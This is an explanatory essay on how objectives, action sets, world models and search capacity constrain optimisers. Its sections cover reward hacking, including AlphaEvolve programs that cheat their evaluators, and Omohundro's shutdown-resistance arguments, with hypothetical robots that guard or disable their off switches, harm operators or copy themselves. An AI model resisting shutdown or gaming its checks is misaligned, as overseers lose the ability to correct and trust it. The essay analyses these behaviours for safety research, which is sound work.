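# Objectives and Action Sets: Which One Constrains a Capable Optimiser?

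## What limits an optimiser, and how can one tell which limit matters?

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible behaviours for one that scores highly on some measure, called its objective. Examples include a chess program that compares lines of play, evolution by natural selection, and the training process that adjusts a neural network so that it earns more reward. Utility functions, reward functions and fitness scores are all objectives. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and the policy set is the set of policies the optimiser can choose from.

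Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they score the system on a proxy, such as the number of tests its code passes, and hope that high scores bring good results by their true objective. Sometimes the system finds a way to score well on the proxy while doing badly by the true objective, which researchers call reward hacking. To prevent this, a designer can change the score or change what the system is able to do. Which of these works better against a capable optimiser is an important question in AI safety, and it is easy to get wrong because two other things also limit an optimiser, and people often attribute the effect of one limit to another.

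### Four limits

From the policies it gets round to examining, an optimiser takes the one with the highest expected score. In symbols, it picks the policy π in S that maximises Ĵ(π), where S is some part of the full policy set Π. Each piece of this corresponds to a limit:

- The objective, J, ranks the policies.
- The action set, meaning the actions open to the system at each step, determines Π, since no policy can call for an action that does not exist.
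- The world model, the system's own representation of what its actions lead to, is the reason for the hat on J. A planner works with predicted scores, and the predictions may be wrong.
- Search capacity determines how much of Π ends up in S.

Some optimisers skip prediction and simply try a policy to see what it scores.

In a chess program, the objective is the result of the game, the action set is the legal moves, and the world model is the rules, which determine the effect of every move exactly. The limit is search capacity, because no program can examine every continuation. Programs look some distance ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are.

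AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, uses a language model to propose changes to a population of programs and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, to score them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls this evaluator the fitness function. Bérczi (2026), a mathematician who used the system, explains in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* that the scoring program defines the reward, and a marked block of code that AlphaEvolve may edit defines the action space. The prompt to the language model influences which edits it proposes, so the prompt is part of the search. The loop itself runs and scores each candidate without a world model, so any foresight comes from the language model.

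A reinforcement learner improves its policy by acting and collecting reward. The designer writes the reward function and the list of actions. Some learners build a world model and plan with it, while others learn only a policy through trial and error. Search capacity mostly means exploration, because training cannot reinforce a sequence of actions that the learner has never tried.

Another case is the language-model agent, a model like those behind chatbots with tools that let it run code or search the web. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) treats the goal as a description in ordinary language and the actions as tool calls and code, which the model writes as text. The instruction therefore states the objective, and the tools supply the actions. This fit is looser than in the other cases because training also rewarded the model (in that paper, for completing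 the task, with a single reward at the end), and nothing guarantees that what it learned to pursue matches its instruction. Its world model is what it has learned about how files, websites and people respond, and its search capacity is the amount of reasoning and the number of attempts it gets.

Describing a system as maximising a utility function is nearly uninformative unless one also specifies what the function may refer to and what options the system has. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, recounts Shah's starting observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even the behaviour of a creature that just twitches. A function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature does at each moment and 0 to everything else gives it a perfect score. A utility function over money alone excludes a good deal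 of behaviour if the creature can earn and lose money, but it excludes nothing if none of the creature's actions affects its money.

### A test for binding limits

In constrained optimisation, a constraint is binding if loosening it would change the solution. If we maximise x subject to x ≤ 5 and x ≤ 9, the first constraint is binding and the second is slack. We can test each of the four limits in the same way, by relaxing it while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the system behaves differently. Relaxing the action set means adding an option, relaxing the world model means correcting or extending it, and relaxing search capacity means allowing more time, computing power or training. An objective has no natural "looser" direction, so the test is to drop the term in question, usually a penalty.

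Suppose an optimiser must take one of the actions below. The designer knows about a, b and c but has never thought of d.

| Action | Proxy score | True value | Proxy score with a penalty of 2 on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| d (unforeseen) | 4 | −5 | 4 |

When the only actions are a, b and c, the optimiser takes c, and the designer gets a true value of 0. The designer can repair this by deleting c, which leaves b as the best remaining action, or by subtracting 2 from c's score, which lowers it to 1 and makes the optimiser choose b. Any penalty above 1 would work. Both repairs raise the true value to 2, and someone who saw only the behaviour could not tell which one the designer had made.

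Now another action, d, becomes available, perhaps because somebody installs a new tool. Its proxy score is 4. Neither deleting c nor penalising it affects d, so the optimiser takes d under both repairs and the true value falls to −5, below the 0 that prompted the repair. If the designer had instead permitted only a and b, the optimiser would still take b, even if the designer had never heard of d. Scoring the system on the true values would also lead it to take b, with or without d. Whether any narrower proxy can be that safe when every policy is available is the subject of theorems about "hackable" pairs of objectives, in which some change of policy raises one objective and lowers the other.

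An optimiser that settles on b could owe this to any of the four limits. Take the version with c deleted:

- d may be impossible, in which case a new tool could bring it within reach.
- d may be possible while the world model wrongly predicts that it scores 0. The good behaviour then lasts until the system learns better.
- The search may stop before it gets to d, and more computing power would carry it there.
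- The objective may contain a penalty on d, which works until someone edits it or the act slips past it.

These systems look identical from the outside. The difference matters because limits such as ignorance and weak search tend to shrink as AI systems improve, without anyone deciding to relax them.

Two limits can also bind at once. If c is available with its penalty of 2 and d is out of reach, dropping the penalty moves the optimiser to c, and adding d moves it to d. Both limits therefore bind, and there is no sensible way to say how much each contributes to the choice of b. When safeguards overlap, both can appear slack in the test. If the designer deletes c and also penalises it, undoing either measure alone changes nothing, but undoing both returns the optimiser to c. Anyone using the test to decide which safeguards to retire would need to try combinations too.

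### Deleting an action or penalising it

In theory, deleting an action c is the extreme case of penalising it. If we subtract a penalty P from c's score, then once P is large enough, the optimiser never chooses c and behaves exactly as if c did not exist.

Programmers can delete actions from a reinforcement learner's options by "masking" them. The learner's network typically gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes masking an action by replacing its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. In the paper's example, four actions with equal scores each have a probability of 0.25. Masking one reduces its probability to practically zero and raises each of the others to 0.33. This counts as deletion because it changes the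 step that selects the action and leaves the reward alone.

The equivalence holds for acts, which a system either chooses or does not, but it fails for outcomes. An unboundedly bad score for "someone gets hurt" would rule out every action with any chance of hurting someone, which in the real world may be every action. Penalties on outcomes therefore have to be finite, so a large enough gain can outweigh them.

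There is a more important practical difference. A penalty works only if the system's own evaluation recognises the act as one of the penalised kind. If the evaluation misses a disguised version of c, that version costs nothing. A missing action needs no recognition by anybody, since there is nothing to evaluate. (A filter that inspects each proposed action and blocks the bad ones sits somewhere in between. It does not depend on the optimiser's evaluation, but it does depend on its own.)

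A learner also has to discover what a penalty applies to, and Huang and Ontañón measured how much this can hurt performance. They trained agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a simplified strategy game, on maps ranging from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. Many commands in the game are invalid, such as an order to a unit on an empty square, and the share of invalid commands grows with the map. A random choice of unit is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3% of the time on the largest. When a mask blocked invalid choices of unit, agents reached an average return of 40 on every map. Agents that instead lost 0.01 points for each invalid command also reached 40 on the smallest map, but only 0.5 on the 10×10 map. A penalty of one point gave a return of zero even on the smallest map, apparently because it discouraged the agents from exploring.

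The experiment also tests whether the mask is a binding limit. When Huang and Ontañón trained agents with the mask and then removed it, the return on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17. Agents trained on that map with neither mask nor penalty had a return of only 0.5. The mask was therefore binding in both cases, but removing it before training had a larger effect than removing it afterwards.

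The forbidden commands, however, were useless. A perfect searcher would have ignored them anyway, so the mask would have been slack. The mask mattered here because the agents had far too little search capacity for the number of commands available, so both limits were binding at once. Narrowing the action set also made the optimiser better at its task, so fewer actions do not necessarily mean a weaker system.

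Unlike a penalty, a mask does not teach the agent to avoid invalid actions. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that a masked action gets no learning signal, so training punishes a valid action that turned out badly more than an invalid one. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask on the largest map, the agents directed about 150 commands per game, out of at most 200, at invalid units.

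### Permitted and forbidden lists

Both repairs failed when d appeared, a pattern the AI safety literature calls *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's page of that name predicts that when programmers exclude bad behaviour one piece at a time, the next-best option will often be something very similar that just avoids the exclusion. In its thought experiment, an AI has the objective of making people happy. As the AI grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 for that, and the next plan uses cocaine. They penalise the known drugs, and the AI considers researching a new one. Later plans include paying humans to administer the heroin and running an advertising campaign for it.

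Arbital's argument applies only when a system searches for whatever meets its criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of a bad option, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because it has only nine squares. A designer who forbids the centre can check that no other square is strategically almost the same, so the ban can be complete. In richer domains, Arbital recommends limiting AI systems to explicitly permitted strategies rather than allowing everything conceivable except what is on a blacklist.

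Patching an objective with ad hoc penalties is common in practice, though a commenter on the article objects that nobody sensible would build a system this way because the design looks doomed from the start. That seems fair as advice to someone starting from scratch. Bérczi ran roughly eleven experiments, revising the scoring between runs as weaknesses came to light, and reports that this took more time than anything else in the project. The aim was to find a function whose value falls as a certain mathematical procedure advances, which would show that the procedure must end. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve found functions that "cheated" by using signals that change with time, such as a count of objects created so far. Such a function can keep falling regardless of the underlying mathematics. As part of the remedy, Bérczi restricted the evolved code's inputs to a fixed set of numbers computed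 from the current state, so it no longer has access to the history of the run.

Agents that work through text are also often limited to a list of permitted actions. *EnvRL* (2026) describes environments that give the agent a set of admissible commands at each step, and the agent typically selects one.

Omissions are also easier to notice in a permitted list than in a forbidden one. If a useful action is missing from a permitted list, the system fails at a task and somebody complains, whereas a dangerous action missing from a forbidden list goes unnoticed until the system takes it. However, a permitted list shuts out good actions that nobody foresaw along with the bad ones.

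### Nominal and effective action sets

A list of permitted actions protects the designer only if it describes what the system can actually cause. The nominal action set is what the designer listed or intended, and the effective action set is everything the system can cause. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the function that evaluates its programs, so tampering with the score is not in its nominal set. Yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's candidate programs sometimes get undeservedly high scores by returning an unexpected type of value. Returning a value was a permitted action, but the designers did not have this effect on the evaluator in mind.

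Computer security has a precise version of this distinction. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, separate permission, which covers what a program may do directly to the objects it can access, from authority, which covers all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. Suppose the program Alice may read the password file and the program Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. To discover this, one has to check what Alice does as well as what Bob is permitted to do.

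Their other example concerns two ways of copying a file on a Unix computer. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. The program needs access to all the user's files, because the user might name any of them. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program already open. The program needs no other access, although on ordinary systems it still runs with all the user's authority. The smallest effective action set that would suffice for the same job is therefore far larger with `cp` than with `cat`.

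Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI agents in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They call the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world "affordances", and advise developers to consider every action that an affordance could enable. This is demanding because a single tool can enable many actions. A command line, for example, lets an agent run almost any program on the machine.

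*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's action set into text, which does not directly alter anything outside the conversation, and structured actions such as tool calls, which can. The division is useful for training, but text can still have indirect effects when a person reads it and acts on it. That person plays the role Alice played for Bob. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further affordances, in which case text alone would have widened the action set.

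In the example with four actions, the list containing a and b keeps out d only if b is not a way of doing d. If b is "run a script" and a script can do d, the designer has unknowingly permitted d. Similarly, a chess-playing robot whose arm can reach the off switch may be able to press it, whatever moves its programmers listed.

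## Would a machine built only to win at chess resist being switched off?

Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Presenting the paper at a conference in March 2008, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot that, unless its designers were very careful, would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

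Chess programs far stronger than any human have existed for years, and none of them has resisted being switched off. Their objective is narrow, but they also have a very small action set and a world model that contains only chess. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that Omohundro was wrong, or that an objective as narrow as winning at chess keeps an optimiser harmless.

### Omohundro's argument

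Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world that are most likely to accomplish it. It makes no difference whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, goes through the reasoning in most detail, for a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players:

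1. If someone unplugs the robot, it cannot win any more games. Preventing that becomes a subgoal.
2. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. Nothing in the utility function counts against murder.
3. Copies of the robot in other places make the loss of any one of them less serious, and together they might win more games.
4. More computing power would help it run its algorithms, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.
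5. If someone tried to make the robot value draughts as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess.

The robot seeks survival and money only because they help it win at chess. Such subgoals are "instrumental", and the claim that very different goals lead to the same subgoals is called instrumental convergence.

Self-improvement is another of the drives, and Omohundro expects attempts to block it to fail whether designers restrict the system's actions or change its objective. Locking the system out of its own code narrows its action set, but it will look for a way round the lock. Giving it a revulsion to changing its code alters its objective, but it might build a second system to run the changed version. In a similar example from Arbital, an AI kept finding new drugs as its programmers penalised the old ones.

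The argument holds only if the system behaves as though it maximises a utility function. Omohundro defends this premise using economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can keep travelling in a circle, spending time and energy without ending up better off. The expected utility theorem shows that an agent can avoid this kind of loss only by acting as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, so a system that improves itself has a reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, doubt that this pressure is so strong. People can be exploited in theory, and sometimes are in practice, as when they buy extended warranties, but they do not generally lose their money repeatedly. The three consider it nearly certain that AI systems could develop these drives, which is the weak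 version of Omohundro's thesis. The strong version, that AI systems very likely would develop them, needs further assumptions. This dispute matters little for the chess robot, because Omohundro stipulates its utility function.

### The search-space objection

Stockfish, a free chess program, examines millions of positions per second, and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Neither does anything to stop a user from closing it. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project that the logician Jan Broersen led at Utrecht University, offers an explanation based on a chess program's search space, the set of possibilities it looks through. The designers define that space as the game of chess, and the program's goal has meaning only within it. The post therefore argues that the program cannot, by definition,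 pursue its goal by stepping outside that space, however much computing power it has.

The author is right that more computing power would not make a chess engine dangerous. With unlimited time, it would play perfect chess and do nothing else, because it searches only chess positions, and none of them contains a plug, an operator or a bank.

A goal that ranks chess results can extend to a larger world if it ignores everything else there. If b is what happens on the board and w is the rest of the world, the larger objective is J′(b, w) = J(b). This objective is still narrow, and Omohundro's robot has one like it, so "impossible by definition" is too strong.

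Giving a robot a chess engine's goal requires decisions, most of which the engine's designers never need to make. Suppose that a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and that somebody unplugs the robot in the middle of a game. If an unfinished game scores 0, a robot in a losing position does better by letting itself be unplugged. If an unfinished game counts as a loss, as it usually does when a player runs out of time, the robot never gains from being unplugged. Its incentive also depends on whether it counts only the present game or, as in Omohundro's version, every game it will ever win.

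The author accepts that a chess program able to use tactics outside the game would find the ones Omohundro describes. For example, if we taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, we should not be surprised if it killed its opponent. But the author objects that assuming such a program begs the question. This objection would be fair if Omohundro's claim were about Stockfish, but he had defined an intelligent system as one that acts in the world. Omohundro blurred this definition in his talk by extending his conclusion to every system that speakers had discussed at the conference.

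Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticises warnings like Omohundro's for assuming an AI that reasons in explicit logical statements, maximises expected utility and never doubts its conclusions. Loosemore argues that a system that took its own fallibility into account would listen when its programmers objected. Loosemore prefers designs in which many weak constraints jointly shape behaviour, as in human minds, and remarks that about seven billion such minds exist, while no logical system has reached human level. This is a reasonable reply to stories in which an AI misunderstands what people mean by happiness, but the chess robot's behaviour doesn't come from a misunderstanding. The robot may correctly detect that the roboticist objects, but its objective gives the objection no weight. Loosemore's alternative would avoid the problem by giving the system a much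 broader objective than winning at chess.

### Relaxing one limit at a time

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess once it is off. The logic is sound, but a planner can act on it only if its world model includes the fact that being off means no chess, and if it can do something to stay on. Stockfish and AlphaZero have neither that fact in their world models nor any action that would keep them on.

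To see how much the objective, action set and world model each matter, suppose a robot starts out with a chess engine's version of all three. It has 100 games to play and wins 60% of the games it plays, on average. There is a 50% chance that its operator will unplug it for good after the tenth game, so its expected total is 33 wins (half of 60 plus half of 6).

| Limits relaxed | What the robot does | Average wins |
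|---|---|---|
| None | Plays chess | 33 |
| Objective | Plays the same chess | 33 |
| Actions | Plays chess, with an odd way of passing | About 33 |
| World model | Plays to please the operator | About 45 |
| Actions and world model | Guards the plug | About 59 |

The designers could relax the objective by adding a bonus of 1,000 points for staying plugged in. The robot's world model does not include the plug, so the robot would predict the same bonus for every move. Adding the same number to every score does not change which score is highest, so the robot would play exactly as before, even though its objective now explicitly rewards survival.

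Suppose instead that the designers keep the original objective and add a command that moves the robot's arm in front of the plug. Using it could nearly double the robot's wins, but the robot cannot predict this because its model predicts only that the pieces stay where they are. If the command uses up a turn, the model treats it as a pass, which the rules of chess do not allow. Passing is occasionally very useful, because in some positions (known as zugzwang) every legal move makes things worse. The robot would therefore sometimes guard its plug in order to pass in an endgame. It would rate a command that pulled the plug out just as highly, because its model would predict the same position.

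If we relax only the world model, the robot knows about the plug and the operator but can still only make legal moves. If the operator's decision doesn't depend on the chess, the robot cannot improve on 33 wins. But suppose the operator likes exciting games, and a flashy style lowers the robot's winning rate to 55% but also lowers the chance of being unplugged to 20%. The robot can then expect about 45 wins (80% of 55 plus 20% of 5.5), so it adopts the flashy style. This is a mild form of resisting shutdown using only legal moves. The moves are the robot's nominal action set, and their influence on the operator is part of its effective action set.

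Now the designers expand both the action set and the world model. Guarding the plug takes as long as one game, which leaves time for 99 games and about 59 wins. The robot guards the plug, although its objective still counts only results on the board. If its model and action set were expanded far enough, copying itself or taking over other computers could also increase its expected wins.

The narrow objective did nothing to prevent this and, if anything, made it worse, because the robot loses no games by harming the operator. In a chess engine, the action set and the world model work like the overlapping safeguards described earlier, because relaxing only one of them changes little or nothing.

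Omohundro's remedy is to give AI systems cooperative goals and subject them to laws and enforcement. Chess engines have no cooperative goals, and their safety comes from two limits that this remedy leaves out.

### How far ignorance of the off switch can be trusted

A chess engine will not learn about its off switch if no information about the switch reaches it. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs. A system can infer some things it was never told, but it could not, for example, work out a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. AlphaZero could play against itself forever without discovering that it runs on electricity. Language models do receive this kind of information, because their training text includes many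 descriptions of computers, power supplies and people switching things off.

A system with no model of its off switch can still learn to block it if its feedback comes from the real world. For example, a physical robot might play ten games per session, win 60% of them and learn by trial and error. Its arm can rest on the left, where it happens to cover the off switch, or on the right. When the arm is on the right, the operator switches the robot off halfway through one session in five. Sessions with the arm on the right therefore average 5.4 wins, against 6 with the arm on the left. A training method that reinforces whatever comes before more wins will tend to move the arm to the left. The results are noisy, but after about 70 sessions in each position the difference would be about twice its standard error.

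This robot never predicts anything about the switch. A planner would need a model to work out what covering the switch would achieve, but this robot learns by covering it and getting a better score.

This happens only if someone uses the switch during training and the lost games count. If the trainers discard every interrupted session, both positions average 6 wins, so training favours neither. AlphaZero also learned from experience, but from simulated games in which nobody tried to switch it off.

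Drexler stresses that systems trained by reinforcement do not necessarily seek reward. This robot's arm, too, could drift to the left out of something like habit rather than to gain reward. Drexler still considers such systems potentially dangerous, and gives the example of one with read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on falling prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. Its objective is narrow, but its actions can have far-reaching effects and its feedback comes from the real world.

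### Optimising hard inside a bounded domain

A more constructive reply to Omohundro is that designers can let a system optimise as hard as it can inside a bounded domain. A chess engine is superhuman even though it does not use many of the ways it could win more often, such as hacking into its opponent's computer or distracting a human player with insults. This does not make it irrational by the standards of the expected utility theorem. Drexler points out that those standards are easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once.

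Drexler argues that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a task of limited scope and duration. Google's translation system, for instance, turns one piece of text into another and has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Acquiring resources or protecting itself for the future would not help with that sentence, even if the system were superintelligent. Translating well may require knowledge of history, sport, chemistry and human motives, so Drexler expects developers to keep adding such knowledge. A translator can have a very broad world model and still be safe, because its objective ends with the sentence and it can only produce text.

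Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation can make a system safer by removing abilities its task does not need. A race car, for example, is built for speed and cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, he argues, if developers penalise an AI system for using computing resources and for causing unwanted side effects, optimisation will remove unnecessary knowledge and planning. This part of the argument has held up less well, because developers have found it worthwhile to train general-purpose language models that translate, write code and plan. A company can use such a model only for translation, but the model still has the other abilities.

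Drexler's argument relies on bounded objectives, which must limit time and resources as well as scope. He recalls a remark from around 1990 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a system could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. This goal concerns a single game, but it doesn't limit the resources a system may use to play that game well.

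Critics of proposals like Drexler's usually reply that much useful work cannot take place inside such a domain. An article in Scientific American describes a hypothetical robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even kill people who might interfere. The objective is about as narrow as winning at chess, but the robot has to move around a building and predict what people will do. A robot that can do this can probably also work out what its off switch is for and reach it.

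Drexler's limits would weaken this incentive but not always remove it. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being switched off on its way to the coffee machine. If the time spent disabling the switch creates a larger risk of missing a deadline, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. With no deadline or penalty for delay, disabling the switch is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly.

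Omohundro's critics have shown that greater intelligence does not by itself make a system act outside its domain. But once a system understands the world and can act in it, a harmless goal does not guarantee that it will be harmless, as Omohundro has shown at least for the kind of maximiser his argument describes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the original arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and offer a formal model instead. Other researchers have since proved theorems about when optimisers seek power.

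The two sides disagree mainly about how much useful work fits inside a bounded domain. Drexler expects essentially all practical tasks to have natural limits on scope and duration, but leaves open how many can follow the translation model, in which the system only turns one text into another. The search-space objection expressed doubt that a fully general search space would be manageable. Language-model agents, which write text and code, now search something close to one. If a designer gives one of these agents a command line and asks it to win a game of chess, the agent's actions and world model both extend well beyond the board.

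## Can a narrow objective be safe to optimise when every policy is available?

An agent with a command line can follow far more policies than a chess engine, even if both have the same narrow objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that when every policy is available, a useful proxy is safe to optimise only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. A narrow objective that ignores differences people care about cannot do this. However, the proof uses a very strict definition of safety, and a proxy can fail it without ever causing trouble in practice.

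### Hackable pairs

The definition compares two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The two reward functions form a hackable pair if the system can choose between some policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy objective and a true objective are a hackable pair if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises one score and lowers the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable, and any policy change that improves the proxy score leaves the true score the same or better.

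Ties do not count as disagreements, so a proxy may give two policies the same score even if one of them is truly better. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is therefore unhackable but useless, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial.

The paper's main example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true rewards are [1, 1, 1]. The robot picks one of eight plans, each a set of rooms to clean.

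Suppose the designer leaves out the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable because when one plan scores higher than another on the proxy, its attic and bedroom cleaning is worth at least 1 more to the owner, and the kitchen can cancel out at most 1. If the designer also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0] and the pair is hackable. Cleaning the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values these plans at 1 and 2.

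Now suppose the robot can only choose from four plans:

| Plan | True reward | Proxy reward [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 |
| All three rooms | 3 | 1 |

Neither column falls as we go down the table, so switching policies can't raise one reward and lower the other. The proxy [1, 0, 0] has therefore become unhackable, even though its values haven't changed.

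Among the original eight plans, the proxy ranks only "attic" and "bedroom and kitchen" the wrong way round. Deleting either would have made it unhackable. If the designer deletes "bedroom and kitchen", a robot that maximises [1, 0, 0] can still clean the attic and then stop, because the other rooms add nothing to its score, leaving the owner with 1 out of a possible 3. If the designer deletes "attic" instead, the robot has to clean at least two rooms to get its point. Improving the score of an unhackable proxy does no damage, but the result can still be poor.

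Designers can also go wrong by ignoring how much each room matters. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher on the proxy than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5. To know which case applies, designers would need a fairly good idea of the true rewards, and they often use a proxy to avoid needing that.

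### Policies that choose at random

The robot's plans so far have been fixed. If it can also choose at random, both of the unhackable pairs become hackable.

With the four permitted plans and the proxy [1, 0, 0], the robot could flip a coin each day and clean either all three rooms or none. On average, this earns a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5, whereas cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The proxy [1, 1, 0] also fails. Cleaning all three rooms with probability 0.4, and none otherwise, earns an average true reward of 1.2 and a proxy reward of 0.8, whereas cleaning only the attic again earns 1 on both.

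We can see why this happens so easily by placing each policy on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for each objective. With the proxy [1, 0, 0], cleaning the attic is at 1/3 on the true scale and 1 on the proxy scale. A policy that cleans everything with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is at p on both scales. If p is between 1/3 and 1, this policy is truly better than cleaning the attic but has a lower proxy score. For any policy with different positions on the two scales, choosing p between those positions produces the same kind of disagreement. Avoiding it requires every policy to have the same position on both scales, in which case the two objectives rank all policies identically.

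Skalse and colleagues use this argument for systems that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Many reinforcement learners instead choose afresh at every step. For example, a learner that tosses a coin once and then walks left or right along a corridor behaves very differently from one that tosses a coin before each step. Theorem 1 covers these learners too, in any Markov decision process (the standard model of reinforcement learning) with a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It states that if the policy set contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set must rank its policies identically. Loosely, a set of policies is open if we can slightly adjust the probability of any action, in any state, without leaving the set. Skalse and colleagues call this having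 "volume".

The proof uses visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state s and an action a, written F(s, a), is the number of times the policy can expect to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. The expected total reward is then a weighted sum:

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a).

This formula is linear in the visit counts. If we picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, a reward function is like an even slope, with straight contour lines joining policies of equal value. If two reward functions slope in different directions, their contour lines cross, and from the crossing point we can step uphill on one slope and downhill on the other. A policy set with volume always has room for such a step, so an unhackable pair must slope in the same direction. Because the slopes are even, two reward functions that agree near one point agree everywhere.

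Even a small change in policy can raise the true reward while lowering the proxy reward. Suppose the cleaning robot cleans only the attic on 40% of days, cleans everything on 30%, and does nothing on the rest. Its average true reward is 1.3, and its average proxy reward under [1, 0, 0] is 0.7. If it instead cleans only the attic on 20% of days and everything on 40%, the true reward rises to 1.4 and the proxy reward falls to 0.6.

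Skalse and colleagues considered two ways to exclude policies that a good learning algorithm would never end up with. One keeps only policies whose score is within some margin of the best, and the other keeps only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. The theorem still applies in both cases, because the remaining set has volume however narrow the margin.

### Finite lists of policies

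The result is more favourable when the system has only a finite number of policies, such as the robot's eight plans. The original version of Theorem 2 stated that every true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks the policies differently from the true reward, provided only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts.

The proof gradually changes the true reward and stops when any further change would reverse the order of two plans. For the cleaning robot, we can start from [1, 1, 1] and lower the reward for the kitchen. At 0.5, whenever the owner strictly prefers one plan to another, the robot still scores higher for the preferred plan. At 0, the first ties appear between plans that the owner values differently, such as "kitchen" and "nothing". This is the unhackable proxy [1, 1, 0]. Below 0, the robot would score higher for doing nothing than for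 cleaning the kitchen, so the pair of rewards would be hackable.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line, a condition its proof had used without stating. If they do, every reward function ranks the policies in order along the line, in the reverse order, or all equally. A non-trivial proxy therefore either agrees completely with the true reward or completely reverses its ranking. This is always the case with only two policies, since any two points lie on a line. The correction is minor because a realistic list of policies will rarely line up like this.

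Theorem 2 is also of limited help to a designer. It proves that an unhackable proxy exists, but the proof constructs that proxy from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down, and the proxy may not be much simpler than the true reward. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions. Its four deterministic policies have 24 possible strict rankings, of which reward functions can produce only 12. In each of the 12, there is just one pair of policies that a proxy can treat as equal without reversing the order of any others or treating all four as equal.

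### What deleting actions achieves

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for one narrow task, such as washing dishes, will invariably be hackable if we regard it as a proxy for people's broader values. Rewarding a system for that task therefore risks behaviour that conflicts with those values. To prevent reward hacking, they argue, designers must limit the set of possible policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or stop maximising rewards altogether. Designers could, for example, train a system to imitate people, or use a quantiliser, which picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one.

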